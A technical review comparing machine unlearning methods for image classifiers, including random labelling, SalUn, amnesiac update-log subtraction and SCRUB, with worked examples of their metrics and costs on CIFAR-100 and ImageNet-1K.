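# Comparing machine unlearning methods on image classifiers, from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet

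## Unlearning in image classifiers and how success is scored

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a machine-learning model that was trained on them. In image classification, the model is a neural network that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, and the examples are labelled photographs. Much of the interest in unlearning comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased, but deleting a photograph from a company's disk does not change the weights of a network already trained on it. Developers also want to undo the effect of wrong labels, or of biased data that they notice only after training.

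Papers on unlearning divide the training images into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which holds the rest. The original model is the classifier before unlearning, trained on both sets. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set only. An unlearning method adjusts the original model's weights, and it succeeds to the extent that it reproduces the retrained model's behavior with a fraction of the computation that retraining requires.

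### The retrained model as the standard

Retraining settles the matter of influence by construction, because a network cannot carry traces of pictures that never entered its training. The formal definitions start from this fact. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, report on an unlearning competition held at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference, and they define success as closeness between two probability distributions. Training involves chance (the initial weights and the order of the images vary with a random seed), so retraining produces a spread of slightly different models, and so does unlearning. Write $A$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the whole training set, $S$ for the forget set and $U$ for the unlearning method. Then $U$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible network weights,

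$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero the distributions coincide, and unlearning is exact. When both are small, no test can reliably tell whether a given network came from retraining or from unlearning. For deep networks the only known route to exact unlearning is to retrain all or part of the model. Most research therefore goes into approximate methods, whose $\varepsilon$ nobody can usually derive from theory.

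The objection to retraining is the time it takes. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs. Retraining a ResNet-50, a standard image network, took 4,667 minutes on one graphics card, a little over three days, and every new deletion request would require retraining again. The unlearning methods that used only the forget set finished in 25 to 34 minutes, while those that also used the retain set took at least 330. The organisers of the NeurIPS competition cut off any entry that ran for more than roughly a fifth of the retraining time.

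Scoring an unlearning method still requires retraining the model, ideally more than once, because unlearning is defined in terms of a distribution of models. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore uses a population of retrained models as its reference, in experiments that begin with the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. Retraining ten models at ImageNet scale would occupy Kim and colleagues' GPU for about a month.

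*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) also reviews two objections in principle to judging unlearning against a retrained model. Thudi and colleagues proved that training on two datasets with no images in common can produce almost the same weights, so matching the retrained model's weights doesn't prove that the forget set has lost its influence. Goel and colleagues argued that retraining with different settings, such as another learning rate, gives a different model, so a method may fail to match one particular retrained model and still have worked. Both objections are sound, but they apply more strongly to comparisons of weights than to comparisons of behaviour. In practice, nearly everyone still uses the retrained model as the standard and compares the networks' outputs.

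### Removing a class and removing individual images

The right output depends on what the forget set contains. In class removal, it contains every training image of one or more classes. The retrained model has no examples of those classes to learn from, so it never predicts their labels, and its forget accuracy, the share of forget images it labels correctly, is zero. In instance removal, the forget set contains selected images whose classes remain in the retain set. The retrained model still learns those classes from the remaining images, and it labels the removed images about as accurately as other images outside its training set.

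*Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) reports both cases on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. After class removal, the retrained model mislabelled all the forget images. After random instance removal, it mislabelled 24.75% of the forget images, giving a forget accuracy of about 75%, close to its test accuracy of 74.57%. An unlearning method with a forget accuracy of zero would therefore match the retrained model in the first experiment but differ from it by about 75 points in the second.

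In instance removal, zero accuracy on the forget images is a failure, because a model retrained without them would still label some of them correctly. Suppose that one CIFAR-100 class consists of 500 photographs of apples, and somebody asks for 20 to be deleted, leaving 480. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) tested instance removal on CIFAR-100 with a smaller network, ResNet-18. The retrained model labelled 55% of the forget images correctly, the same as its accuracy on test images, while the original model scored 98% on the forget images and 56% on the test images. At the 55% rate, a retrained model would recognise about 11 of the 20 deleted apples.

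Suppose that an unlearning method brings the count down to 0 of 20. If the photographs were new to the network, and its errors on them were independent, the chance of missing all 20 would be 0.45 to the power of 20, or about one in nine million. A person who holds the photographs and can query the model would rightly conclude that they had once been in the training set and that someone had since removed them. The deletion is also incomplete, because a network that recognises other apples can miss exactly these 20 only if its weights still contain something specific to them. Kurmanji and colleagues argue more generally that, for privacy, forget error should be as high as the retrained model's and no higher.

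They allow an exception when the purpose is to remove a harmful bias or outdated information. The developer may then want the model never to give the old label again, so the goal is the highest possible forget error. This is reasonable, but it differs from matching the retrained model, and a method built for it can score poorly on a privacy test.

The target forget accuracy in instance removal also depends on the data and the training recipe. It was 55% in Cadet and colleagues' experiment and 75% in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, on the same dataset. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the retrained model in *SalUn* (2023) mislabels only about 5% of the forget images, so the target there is about 95%.

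A hybrid case falls between the two kinds of removal. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 fall into 20 broader groups, and a researcher can train a classifier on the 20 group labels and then delete all the images of one finer class. The retain set still has images with the same group label, but none quite like the deleted ones. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that the retrained model's behaviour on the deleted images differed completely from one such subclass to the next. Presumably the retrained model still recognises a subclass that resembles the others in its group, but not one that looks very different. In this case, researchers have to retrain a model to find out what behaviour unlearning should match.

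### Four accuracies and the average gap

Most papers on class removal report four accuracies. Forget accuracy and retain accuracy are the model's accuracy on the forget set and the retain set, which both contain training images. Test-forget accuracy uses held-out images of the removed classes, and test-retain accuracy uses held-out images of the remaining classes. The two test accuracies show whether a change extends to images outside the training set. Instance removal keeps every class, so papers on it usually report a single test accuracy instead of these two.

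The average gap condenses these numbers. For each accuracy, take the absolute difference between the unlearned model and the retrained model, then average the differences. Kim and colleagues' reference models for the removal of 100 random ImageNet-1K classes give a worked case, in percent:

| | Forget | Retain | Test-forget | Test-retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 76.5 |
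| Retrained model | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 75.6 |
| Gap | 79.2 | 4.1 | 76.1 | 0.9 |

The average gap in the bottom row, 40.1, is the score for leaving the model unchanged. Lower is better, and zero is a perfect match. A network that labels every image wrongly would have gaps of 0, 76.0, 0 and 75.6. Their average is 37.9, which is better than the unchanged model's score. An average gap in the thirties on this task can therefore mean a useless model, and a reader needs the separate accuracies to tell whether it does.

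Kim and colleagues also combine the four gaps into one score, which they call AGL. They express each gap as a fraction, subtract it from 1 and multiply the four results, so a perfect score is 1 and one large gap pulls the whole score towards zero. The untouched original model and the ruined network both score near zero, as they should, at about 0.05 and 0.06.

Many papers also run a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training set. After successful instance removal, the attack should do no better than chance at telling forget images from new ones. The attack is less suited to class removal because, as *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out, the forget images then differ in content from the test images and are easy to tell apart for that reason alone.

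Papers compute the average gap from different metrics. *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (2025) combines forget, retain and test accuracy with the attack result. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) combines an attack score with three accuracies for random instance removal and four for class removal. Comparing an average gap of 2 in one paper with 3 in another therefore reveals little about which method is better. The labels can also be misleading. The "unlearning accuracy" in the *SalUn* tables is the error rate on the forget set, so a high value means a low forget accuracy.

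The retrained model itself is another source of disagreement. In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), two of whom had also worked on the 2025 study, repeated the removal of 100 random ImageNet-1K classes from a ResNet-50. The original models in the two papers are almost identical, with retain accuracies of 80.0% and 80.1%, but the retrained model's retain accuracy is 84.5% in the newer paper and 76.0% in the older one. An unlearned model with a retain accuracy of 80% would therefore be 4 points above the standard in the older paper and 4.5 points below it in the newer one. This difference illustrates Goel and colleagues' objection and is large enough to reorder methods that differ by a point or two.

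An accuracy gap of zero is necessary for success, but it is fairly weak evidence of it. *Designing to Forget* (2026) notes that two models can reach the same accuracy while making different mistakes, and it proposes comparing their predictions on the test set directly.

### From CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-1K

Three datasets mark out the range of scales in this literature.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Images per class |
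|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 for training, 32 × 32 pixels each | 100 | 500 |
| Tiny ImageNet | about 110,000, held-out images included | 200 | about 550, held-out images included |
| ImageNet-1K | about 1.28 million for training | 1,000 | about 1,300 |

ImageNet-1K has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each, and the CIFAR-100 model overfitted far more. Before any unlearning, it labelled about 97% of its training images correctly, but only 75% of the test images from the classes to be retained. On ImageNet-1K, the figures were 80% and 76%.

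In instance removal, if the retrained model treats removed images like test images, forget accuracy should fall by about 22 points on CIFAR-100 but only 3 or 4 on ImageNet-1K. A method that did nothing would therefore come within a few points of the correct forget accuracy on ImageNet-1K, so accuracy alone can hardly distinguish good methods from ineffective ones. Class removal doesn't have this problem because the target forget accuracy is zero on both datasets and the original model starts far above it.

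Until 2025, few researchers had tested unlearning for classifiers on ImageNet-1K. Kim and colleagues tabulate the protocols of eight earlier papers, published between 2020 and 2024, and none of the entries lists it. The largest dataset in the table is Tiny ImageNet, which appears twice and is less than a tenth the size of ImageNet-1K. The other datasets listed are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives the number of classes removed for seven of the papers. Six removed a single class, and the other removed between one and ten. However, the table names only the main dataset for most papers, and Kim and colleagues mention elsewhere that earlier work removed five ImageNet-1K classes. Kim and colleagues removed 100 to 300 classes in their own experiments.

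The terms used at the time reflect those habits. In 2023, Kurmanji and colleagues used "large-scale" for experiments on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 or a similar face dataset, and "small-scale" for experiments on five classes with 100 training images each.

Small datasets remain common. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) removes up to 20 classes from Tiny ImageNet, its largest dataset. *Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) tests deleting classes, subclasses and single instances on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of touch recordings from remote-controlled robots. *Designing to Forget* does include ImageNet-1K, removing one class at a time and averaging over ten classes.

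## Random labelling and amnesiac unlearning

Random labelling makes a classifier forget an image by training it further on that image with a wrong label. In amnesiac unlearning, the developer records how each batch of images changes the weights during training, and later subtracts the changes from batches containing the image. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) described both methods, and later papers have used the word "amnesiac" for either one.

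### One step of random labelling

Let $S$ be the forget set, $K$ the number of classes, and $p_\theta(k\mid x)$ the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to class $k$ for image $x$. For each forget image, draw a label $\tilde y(x)$ at random from the $K-1$ wrong ones. Random labelling then lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\log p_\theta(\tilde y(x)\mid x).$$

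This is the ordinary training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, with the wrong label in place of the right one.

Suppose the original model gives a CIFAR-100 photograph of an apple a probability of 0.95 for apple, 0.03 for pear and 0.001 for lamp, and the random draw picks lamp as the new label. The loss is $-\ln 0.001$, or about 6.9. The network computes its probabilities from a raw score for each class. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class $k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the drawn label and $p_k$ for every other class, which gives 0.95 for apple, 0.03 for pear and −0.999 for lamp. The training step moves the weights against the derivatives, so the apple score falls sharply, the lamp score rises sharply and the pear score falls a little. In practice, each step averages the derivatives over a batch of images.

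The effect of random labelling depends on whether the wrong label stays the same. If an apple image is labelled "lamp" in every epoch (one pass through the training images), the network can memorise that label, bringing the loss down to zero and becoming confident in the wrong answer. If the image gets a new random wrong label each epoch, the network can do no better than give all 99 wrong classes equal probability, so it learns to be uncertain, with an average loss of $\ln 99$, about 4.6.

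A retrained model that had never seen an apple would probably mistake it for a pear or an orange. In class removal, random labelling can match the retrained model's forget accuracy of zero and still give quite different wrong answers. In instance removal, even the accuracy is wrong if training runs to the end, because the loss is lowest when the network misclassifies every forget image. Training has to stop before forget accuracy falls below the retrained model's, and how far it falls depends on the learning rate and number of epochs.

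### Which images take part

Kim and colleagues ran random labelling on the forget images alone. An epoch takes about a tenth of the usual time, because the 100 ImageNet-1K classes to be forgotten hold about a tenth of the training images. But the loss has no term to preserve accuracy on the other 900 classes, so only a low learning rate and a small number of steps limit the damage to them.

The alternative is to train on the retain images as well, with their true labels $y(x)$. With $D$ for the whole training set, the loss becomes

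$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\Big[\sum_{x\in S}\log p_\theta(\tilde y(x)\mid x)+\sum_{x\in D\setminus S}\log p_\theta(y(x)\mid x)\Big].$$

Cadet and colleagues trained on forget and retain images together and redrew the wrong labels every epoch. The experiments with LoTUS, a newer unlearning method, also used the full training set for this baseline. An epoch then takes as much compute as an epoch of ordinary training, and forget images make up a much smaller share of each batch. With 100 ImageNet classes to remove, a batch of 256 holds about 26 relabelled images and 230 correctly labelled ones. With a single class to remove, most batches hold no relabelled images. The same learning rate can therefore be too high for one version and too low for the other, and a score for "random labelling" is hard to interpret without knowing which images were used.

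The original method also kept the retain images in the training data. To remove a class, Graves and colleagues gave each of its images a random wrong label and continued training on the modified dataset. To remove individual images, they replaced each one with a few copies that had random wrong labels. Copies with different labels push the network towards uncertainty, much as redrawing the labels does.

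On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, accuracy on the target data fell very low within two epochs and was practically zero after five, while accuracy on the other data stayed high. With the comparison method, further training without the target data, accuracy on the target data was still about 40% after ten epochs. Graves and colleagues call this "naive retraining", but it starts from the trained weights, so it is fine-tuning and gives little evidence of how a retrained model would behave. Their experiment shows that relabelling quickly destroys a network's ability to recognise the target, but not that the resulting network resembles one never trained on the target data.

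### SalUn: relabelling with part of the network frozen

SalUn adds one step before random labelling. It computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set, with the original labels and at the original weights, and keeps only the weights where that gradient is large. Writing $\theta_i$ for a single weight and $L_S$ for this loss, the mask is

$$m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \left|\partial L_S/\partial\theta_i\right|\ge\gamma,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

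Random labelling then changes only the weights with $m_i=1$. Setting the threshold $\gamma$ to the median gradient size freezes half the weights. The idea is that the weights with large gradients most affect predictions on the forget images, so changing only these should spare the other classes.

The mask's weakness is that it is based only on the forget images, so it can select weights that also matter for the retain images. Vahedifar and colleagues found this problem while developing their own method, which divides a network's weights into groups. When they scored importance on the forget set alone, they couldn't distinguish weights that mattered only for the forget images from shared ones, and changing the top-scoring weights reduced retain accuracy. Their final method scores every weight on both sets. By its thresholds, only about 0.06% of the weights mattered mainly for the forget set.

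They also compared SalUn with a random mask, but on an image generator rather than a classifier. The task was to stop Stable Diffusion from producing nudity. A detector found nudity in 0.6% of the relevant images after SalUn and in none with the random mask, which also changed unrelated images slightly less. It is therefore unclear how much SalUn's choice of weights contributes. Freezing any sizeable part of the network may account for much of the effect.

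### Pseudo-labelling: a plausible wrong label

Pseudo-labelling keeps the training procedure and changes only the target. If $F$ is the set of removed classes and $\theta_T$ are the weights of the original model, each forget image gets the label

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_{k\notin F}\,p_{\theta_T}(k\mid x),$$

the retained class that the original model finds most likely. The apple from the example becomes a pear. The starting loss is $-\ln 0.03$, about 3.5 instead of 6.9, because the network already leans that way.

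The difference is larger across the whole class. Random labels spread 500 apples over 99 classes, about five to each, and nothing in the photographs predicts which label an apple gets. Pseudo-labels assign similar apples to the same few classes. The network can fit them by moving the boundary between apples and pears, with less change elsewhere, and its mistakes are then more like those of a retrained model.

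They needn't be the same mistakes, since the forget images influenced how the original model ranks classes. Vahedifar and colleagues make this point about their own method, which masks the removed classes in the original model's output. Masking removes those classes' probabilities but not the influence of their images on the remaining probabilities. Pseudo-labelling also suits only class removal. In instance removal, the image's own class remains available and the original model will usually rank it first, so the "new" label would be the old one.

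Random labelling has a related flaw when it removes many classes at once. Suppose each forget image gets a random label from any class but its own. With 100 of 1,000 classes to remove, 99 of the 999 possible labels belong to other removed classes, so about a tenth of the forget images would train the network to keep predicting classes it should forget. Drawing labels only from the retained classes avoids this.

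### How the update log works

Amnesiac unlearning in the strict sense needs preparation before training starts. Training changes the weights after each batch by some amount $\Delta_t$, so the final weights are the initial weights plus the sum of all updates. The developer stores the updates, together with a list of which images were in which batch. When a deletion request arrives, the developer looks up the set $B_S$ of batches that contained at least one forget image and subtracts their updates from the trained weights:

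$$\theta' = \theta_T-\sum_{t\in B_S}\Delta_t .$$

Subtracting the logged updates takes almost no time and doesn't require the images, whereas random labelling requires the owner to keep the sensitive data until the extra training is over. Graves and colleagues think this is acceptable because European rules allow up to a month for erasure. But the log is itself a record of how the deleted images changed the network, so the owner would presumably have to erase the entries for those images too.

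The result differs from the retrained model. Graves and colleagues explain that if a developer trains on batches 0, 1 and 2 and then subtracts the update from batch 1, the update from batch 2 is still the one computed after batch 1 had changed the weights. For example, suppose a network has a single weight that starts at 0, and each batch moves it halfway towards a target. The targets are 2, 10 and 2, and the forget image is in batch 1.

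| | Weight before | Update | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 0, target 2 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Batch 1, target 10 | 1 | +4.5 | 5.5 |
| Batch 2, target 2 | 5.5 | −1.75 | 3.75 |

Subtracting the middle update gives a weight of 3.75 − 4.5 = −0.75, whereas retraining on batches 0 and 2 gives 1.5. The last update was large and negative because it corrected for the middle batch, and that correction stays in the weight after the middle update is subtracted. The correction is a trace of the forget image, so subtracting logged updates doesn't achieve exact unlearning even on this tiny problem.

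Momentum makes the problem worse. Many training recipes add 0.9 times the previous update to each new one to smooth the path, so a batch's gradient contributes to its own update and, with shrinking weight, to all later ones. At a constant learning rate, only a tenth ($1-0.9$) of the gradient's direct effect falls in its own update. Subtracting that update leaves the other nine tenths in place and also removes contributions from earlier batches unrelated to the forget image.

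### How many batches a deletion touches

Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the logged updates for whole batches, which also removes the contributions of the retain images in them. If a fraction $f$ of the training images is in the forget set and each batch holds $b$ shuffled images, about $1-(1-f)^b$ of the batches contain at least one forget image.

| Deletion | Share of images | Batch size | Share of batches |
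|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CIFAR-100 image | 0.002% | 128 | 0.3% |
| 4 CIFAR-100 images | 0.008% | 128 | 1% |
| 1 CIFAR-100 class | 1% | 128 | 72% |
| 1 ImageNet-1K image | 0.00008% | 256 | 0.02% |
| 50 ImageNet-1K images | 0.004% | 256 | 1% |
| 1 ImageNet-1K class | 0.1% | 256 | 23% |
| 100 ImageNet-1K classes | 10% | 256 | practically 100% |

Graves and colleagues found that accuracy stays close to its old level when the developer removes 1% of the batches or less, and drops quickly beyond that. In their experiments, a little further training restored the lost accuracy. They used a ResNet-18 on small images, so 1% is only a rough guide for other networks. If the 1% limit holds, a developer can delete about 4 images from CIFAR-100 and 50 from ImageNet-1K.

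Their own CIFAR-100 experiment removed about 6% of the batches, far below the 72% in the table. With shuffled data, removing a whole class would affect so few batches only if each batch held about six images. So either the batches were very small or the target was much smaller than a class. Either way, the experiment is a milder test than removing a class at an ordinary batch size.

Removing a single class affects a smaller share of training batches on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-100, because each class is a smaller part of the data, but that share is still 23%, far above 1%. An affected batch contains on average only 1.1 images of the class, so subtracting its logged update also removes what the network learned from about 255 other images. When 100 classes must be removed, almost every batch in the training run is affected. Subtracting all these updates returns the network to its initial random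 weights, and the "repair" that follows is retraining from scratch.

### What the log costs to store

Storage looks like the obvious obstacle at ImageNet scale. Each update is as large as the network itself, which for a ResNet-50 is about 102 megabytes (25.6 million weights at four bytes each). With batches of 256, an epoch of ImageNet-1K has about 5,005 updates. Training for 182 epochs produces about 911,000 updates, and logging them all takes 93 terabytes.

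Storing the log would probably not cost less than retraining here, although Graves and colleagues argue that storage usually does. The disks would cost about 1,400 dollars at an assumed 15 dollars per terabyte. The 78-hour retraining run by Kim and colleagues would cost about 230 dollars at an assumed 3 dollars an hour, so the log would have to replace six such runs to recover the cost of the disks.

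A developer who knows in advance what might need deleting can store much less. Graves and colleagues suggest keeping only the updates from batches that contain such data, which for one ImageNet class means about 21 terabytes. The formula uses only the sum of the updates, so the developer could instead keep a running total for each class. Each total takes 102 megabytes, and totals for all 1,000 classes take 102 gigabytes. These totals only work for deleting one class, because a batch with images from two classes is counted in both totals, and subtracting both would remove its update twice. Running totals don't save space for individual images, since 1.28 million of them would take 131 terabytes, more than the full log.

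Storage can therefore be reduced for deleting whole classes, but subtracting their updates ruins the network. Deleting individual images does little damage but still requires an enormous log. Realistically, the log is useful for deleting a few dozen images from a large training set, ideally ones the developer had marked as sensitive beforehand, although later updates still retain a trace of them.

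### The log in a 2026 comparison

Vahedifar and colleagues ran a baseline called "Amnesiac" for class removal only, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and their touch recordings, with two networks and three random seeds. They list its running time as 0.00 seconds and give it no row in their tables of selected hyper-parameters. Both facts fit the update-log version of amnesiac unlearning, because relabelling requires training and needs at least a learning rate and a number of epochs.

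Forget accuracy fell to zero every time, and so did almost everything else. These are the results for ResNet-18, in percent for accuracy, which here covers the test images of all classes, and in points for the average gap:

| Dataset | Test accuracy, retrained | Test accuracy, Amnesiac | Average gap, original model | Average gap, Amnesiac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9 | 10.0 | 27.6 | 39.4 |
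| CIFAR-100 | 70.0 | 1.3 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Touch recordings | 78.2 | 5.0 | 23.5 | 37.9 |

Doing nothing gave a better average gap than applying the method. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was exactly 10% on all three seeds, which is what a network scores when it gives every image the same label.

This collapse can be predicted from the share of batches that contain the deleted class. One CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the data, so at a batch size of 128 practically every batch contains some of it, and subtracting those batches' updates leaves an untrained network. On CIFAR-100, about 28% of the updates would remain at that batch size, but they were computed for a network in a different state, and adding them to the initial weights doesn't produce a working classifier. A running time of zero also rules out the repair training that Graves and colleagues recommend after a large deletion. The experiment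 therefore tests subtraction alone on a large deletion, although they recommended subtraction for small deletions and relabelling for large ones.

The failure doesn't show in the paper's ranking, which awards medals for each column of results and adds up the points, with three for gold. On the touch recordings with ResNet-18, the collapsed network ranked first with five golds: forget accuracy, resistance to a membership inference attack, two tests of how quickly the network relearns the forget set, and running time. A network with no knowledge scores well in all of these columns. Over all three datasets, the collapsed network came second with 39 points, one point behind the method the paper proposes.

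### Telling the two methods apart

Part of the confusion comes from the original paper, *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, which calls its relabelling method "Unlearning" and its log-based method "Amnesiac Unlearning". Some later papers credit random labelling to Graves and colleagues, and others to Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, whose *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* appeared in 2020. Some published code uses the name "amnesiac" for a routine that relabels images and trains on them. Vahedifar and colleagues use a baseline that behaves like the log-based method, but their survey of earlier work lists the work of Graves and colleagues among methods that add noise or change labels.

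*An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (2024) probably used random labelling for the rows marked "Amnesiac". The best evidence is the running time, which is roughly 1,000 to 1,200 seconds, about half the 2,149 seconds for retraining. Subtraction alone wouldn't take a quarter of an hour, although subtraction followed by a long repair phase could. Accuracy on the retained data is about 93.5%, compared with 95.7% before unlearning.

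It also helps to check where the original model came from. Anyone who downloads a trained network has no record of its updates, so they cannot use the log, whatever the table calls the method. The same applies to a paper that describes no special bookkeeping during training. If an "amnesiac" method removes 100 ImageNet classes in much less time than retraining and still classifies the other 900 well, it is almost certainly random labelling, because subtracting the logged updates would have destroyed the model's ability to classify. Neither Graves and colleagues nor Vahedifar and colleagues tried the log on ImageNet, so the case against using it on that dataset rests on the arithmetic.

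## SCRUB and the methods it is compared with

Kurmanji and colleagues introduced SCRUB in 2023. It trains a copy of the original model to disagree with the original on forget images and agree with it on retain images. Unlike random labelling, which trains the network on a specific wrong label for each forget image, SCRUB doesn't specify a replacement label. The name stands for "SCalable Remembering and Unlearning unBound", where "unbound" means that the method doesn't rely on the assumptions behind earlier methods with formal guarantees. SCRUB has no such guarantee, so the evidence for it is experimental.

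### Teacher, student and loss

SCRUB borrows from knowledge distillation, a technique in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher here is the original model, whose weights $\theta_T$ never change. The student starts with the same weights. For an image $x$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the student's class probabilities have moved from the teacher's:

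$$d(x;\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{\theta_T}(k\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_{\theta_T}(k\mid x)}{p_\theta(k\mid x)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. With $D\setminus S$ for the retain set and $y(x)$ for the true label, the full loss is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D\setminus S|}\sum_{x\in D\setminus S}\Big[\alpha\,d(x;\theta)-\gamma\ln p_\theta(y(x)\mid x)\Big]-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}d(x;\theta).$$

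The weight $\alpha$ controls how closely the student must follow the teacher on retain images, and $\gamma$ controls how much the true labels of those images count. The last term is subtracted, so the loss falls as the student and teacher disagree more on the forget images.

Take a classifier with three classes, one forget image (an apple) and one retain image (a lamp), partway through unlearning:

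| | Apple | Pear | Lamp | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget image, teacher | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | |
| Forget image, student | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.796 |
| Retain image, teacher | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | |
| Retain image, student | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.051 |

With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both at 1, the loss is 0.051 + 0.223 − 0.796 = −0.522, where 0.223 is $-\ln 0.80$, the cross-entropy on the lamp. Before unlearning, both divergences were zero and the loss was 0.105. The student now does worse on the lamp, but the loss is much lower because the divergence on the apple is subtracted.

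The divergence on forget images has no upper limit, because the student's probability is in the denominator. The apple term is $0.90\ln(0.90/p)$, where $p$ is the student's probability for apple, so every tenfold drop in $p$ adds about 2.1 to the divergence. The push doesn't weaken either, because the derivative of the divergence with respect to the apple score is $p-0.90$, which stays near −0.90 once $p$ is tiny. By then the student has stopped predicting apple, and further pushing mostly disturbs weights used for other classes. The retain terms can't fall below zero, but the loss subtracts a divergence that can grow without limit, so it has no minimum, training never converges, and the user has to decide when to stop.

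*f-SCRUB*, a later variant, replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with others from the same family. Some of these are bounded, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed $\ln 2$ (about 0.69).

The retain term has its own weakness in class removal. If the original model gives a retained pear a 3% probability of being an apple, matching the teacher means keeping that 3%, whereas a model retrained without apples would not have learned to predict that class. The loss on the true labels, weighted by $\gamma$, pushes this probability down.

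### Alternating between pushing and restoring

When Kurmanji and colleagues minimised the whole loss at once, it oscillated, because the two goals pull shared weights in opposite directions. SCRUB therefore takes them in turn:

1. Train for one epoch on the forget images, raising their divergence. The paper calls this a "max-step", although it contains many weight updates.
2. Train for one epoch on the retain images, lowering the two retain terms (a "min-step").
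3. Repeat both for a set number of rounds, then run restoring epochs alone to repair the remaining damage.

The aim is to stop when forget error has risen but retain error has not. Kurmanji and colleagues tested each part of this schedule on CIFAR-5, a five-class subset of CIFAR-10. Pushing alone also ruined accuracy on the retain and validation images. With too few pushing epochs, the restoring epochs brought the forgotten labels back. Without the final restoring epochs, the network never reached a good balance. This last finding is hard to reconcile with their listed settings, which give ten pushing and ten restoring epochs for the same network and dataset, apparently leaving no restoring epochs for the end.

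The number of updates in an epoch also grows with the forget set. With 4,000 forget images from one CIFAR-10 class and batches of 512, a pushing epoch had 8 updates before restoration began. Removing 100 ImageNet-1K classes with the same batch size would mean about 250 updates in a row, with none in between to preserve accuracy on the other 900 classes. A schedule that works on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor guide to ImageNet-1K. In *Erase at the Core*, Lee and colleagues found that SCRUB's retain accuracy on ImageNet-1K was 12 points below the retrained model's.

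Temperature is a number, chosen by the user, that divides the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Distillation methods often use it, but SCRUB's formula omits it, which is the same as setting it to 1.

| Setting | Values in the 2023 paper | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$, agreement with teacher | 0.1 to 3 | Student drifts on retain images | Student keeps the teacher's traces of removed classes |
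| $\gamma$, true retain labels | 0.1 to 3 | Less protection for retain accuracy | Forgetting may stop short |
| Temperature | None in the formula | Only the top class counts, and updates become violent | Predictions look alike, so push and pull both weaken |
| Pushing epochs | 2 to 10 | Restoring epochs undo the forgetting | Retain accuracy collapses |
| Restoring epochs | 3 to 10 | Damage remains | Long running time, and forget accuracy may recover |
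| Learning rate | 0.0005 at first, then a tenth of that | Little changes | Accuracy swings back and forth |
| Forget batch size | 8 to 512 | Many pushing updates per epoch, so more damage | Too few updates to forget |
| Retain batch size | 32 to 256 | Slow epochs that may undo the forgetting | Too few updates to repair the damage |

Retain error stayed low in all 25 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ that Kurmanji and colleagues tried. The schedule needed more care, and their 12 main experiments used 9 different combinations of batch sizes and epoch counts. They describe lowering the learning rate partway through as crucial for controlling the oscillation.

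### Rewinding when forgetting goes too far

SCRUB drives forget error as high as it can, which may be too high for privacy. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore added a second stage, SCRUB+R, which doesn't require a retrained model. The user saves the network after every epoch and holds out images with the same mix of classes as the forget set. When training ends, the final network's error on the held-out images becomes the target. The user then goes back to the saved network whose forget error is closest to the target.

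The reasoning is that the final network has forgotten the deleted images as far as it can, so whatever it gets right on new images of the same kind must come from the retain set. This fails if the pushing has reduced accuracy on the whole class, because the error on held-out images is then too high, and so is the target. Rewinding also doesn't help when SCRUB has forgotten too little, as Kurmanji and colleagues acknowledge.

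They tested it by removing the influence of 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. An attacker then used the model's losses to try to distinguish those images from test images of the same class. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| | Forget error (%) | Attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| Retrained model | 29.3 | 54.0 |
| SCRUB | 71.7 | 78.0 |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 19.3 | 58.7 |

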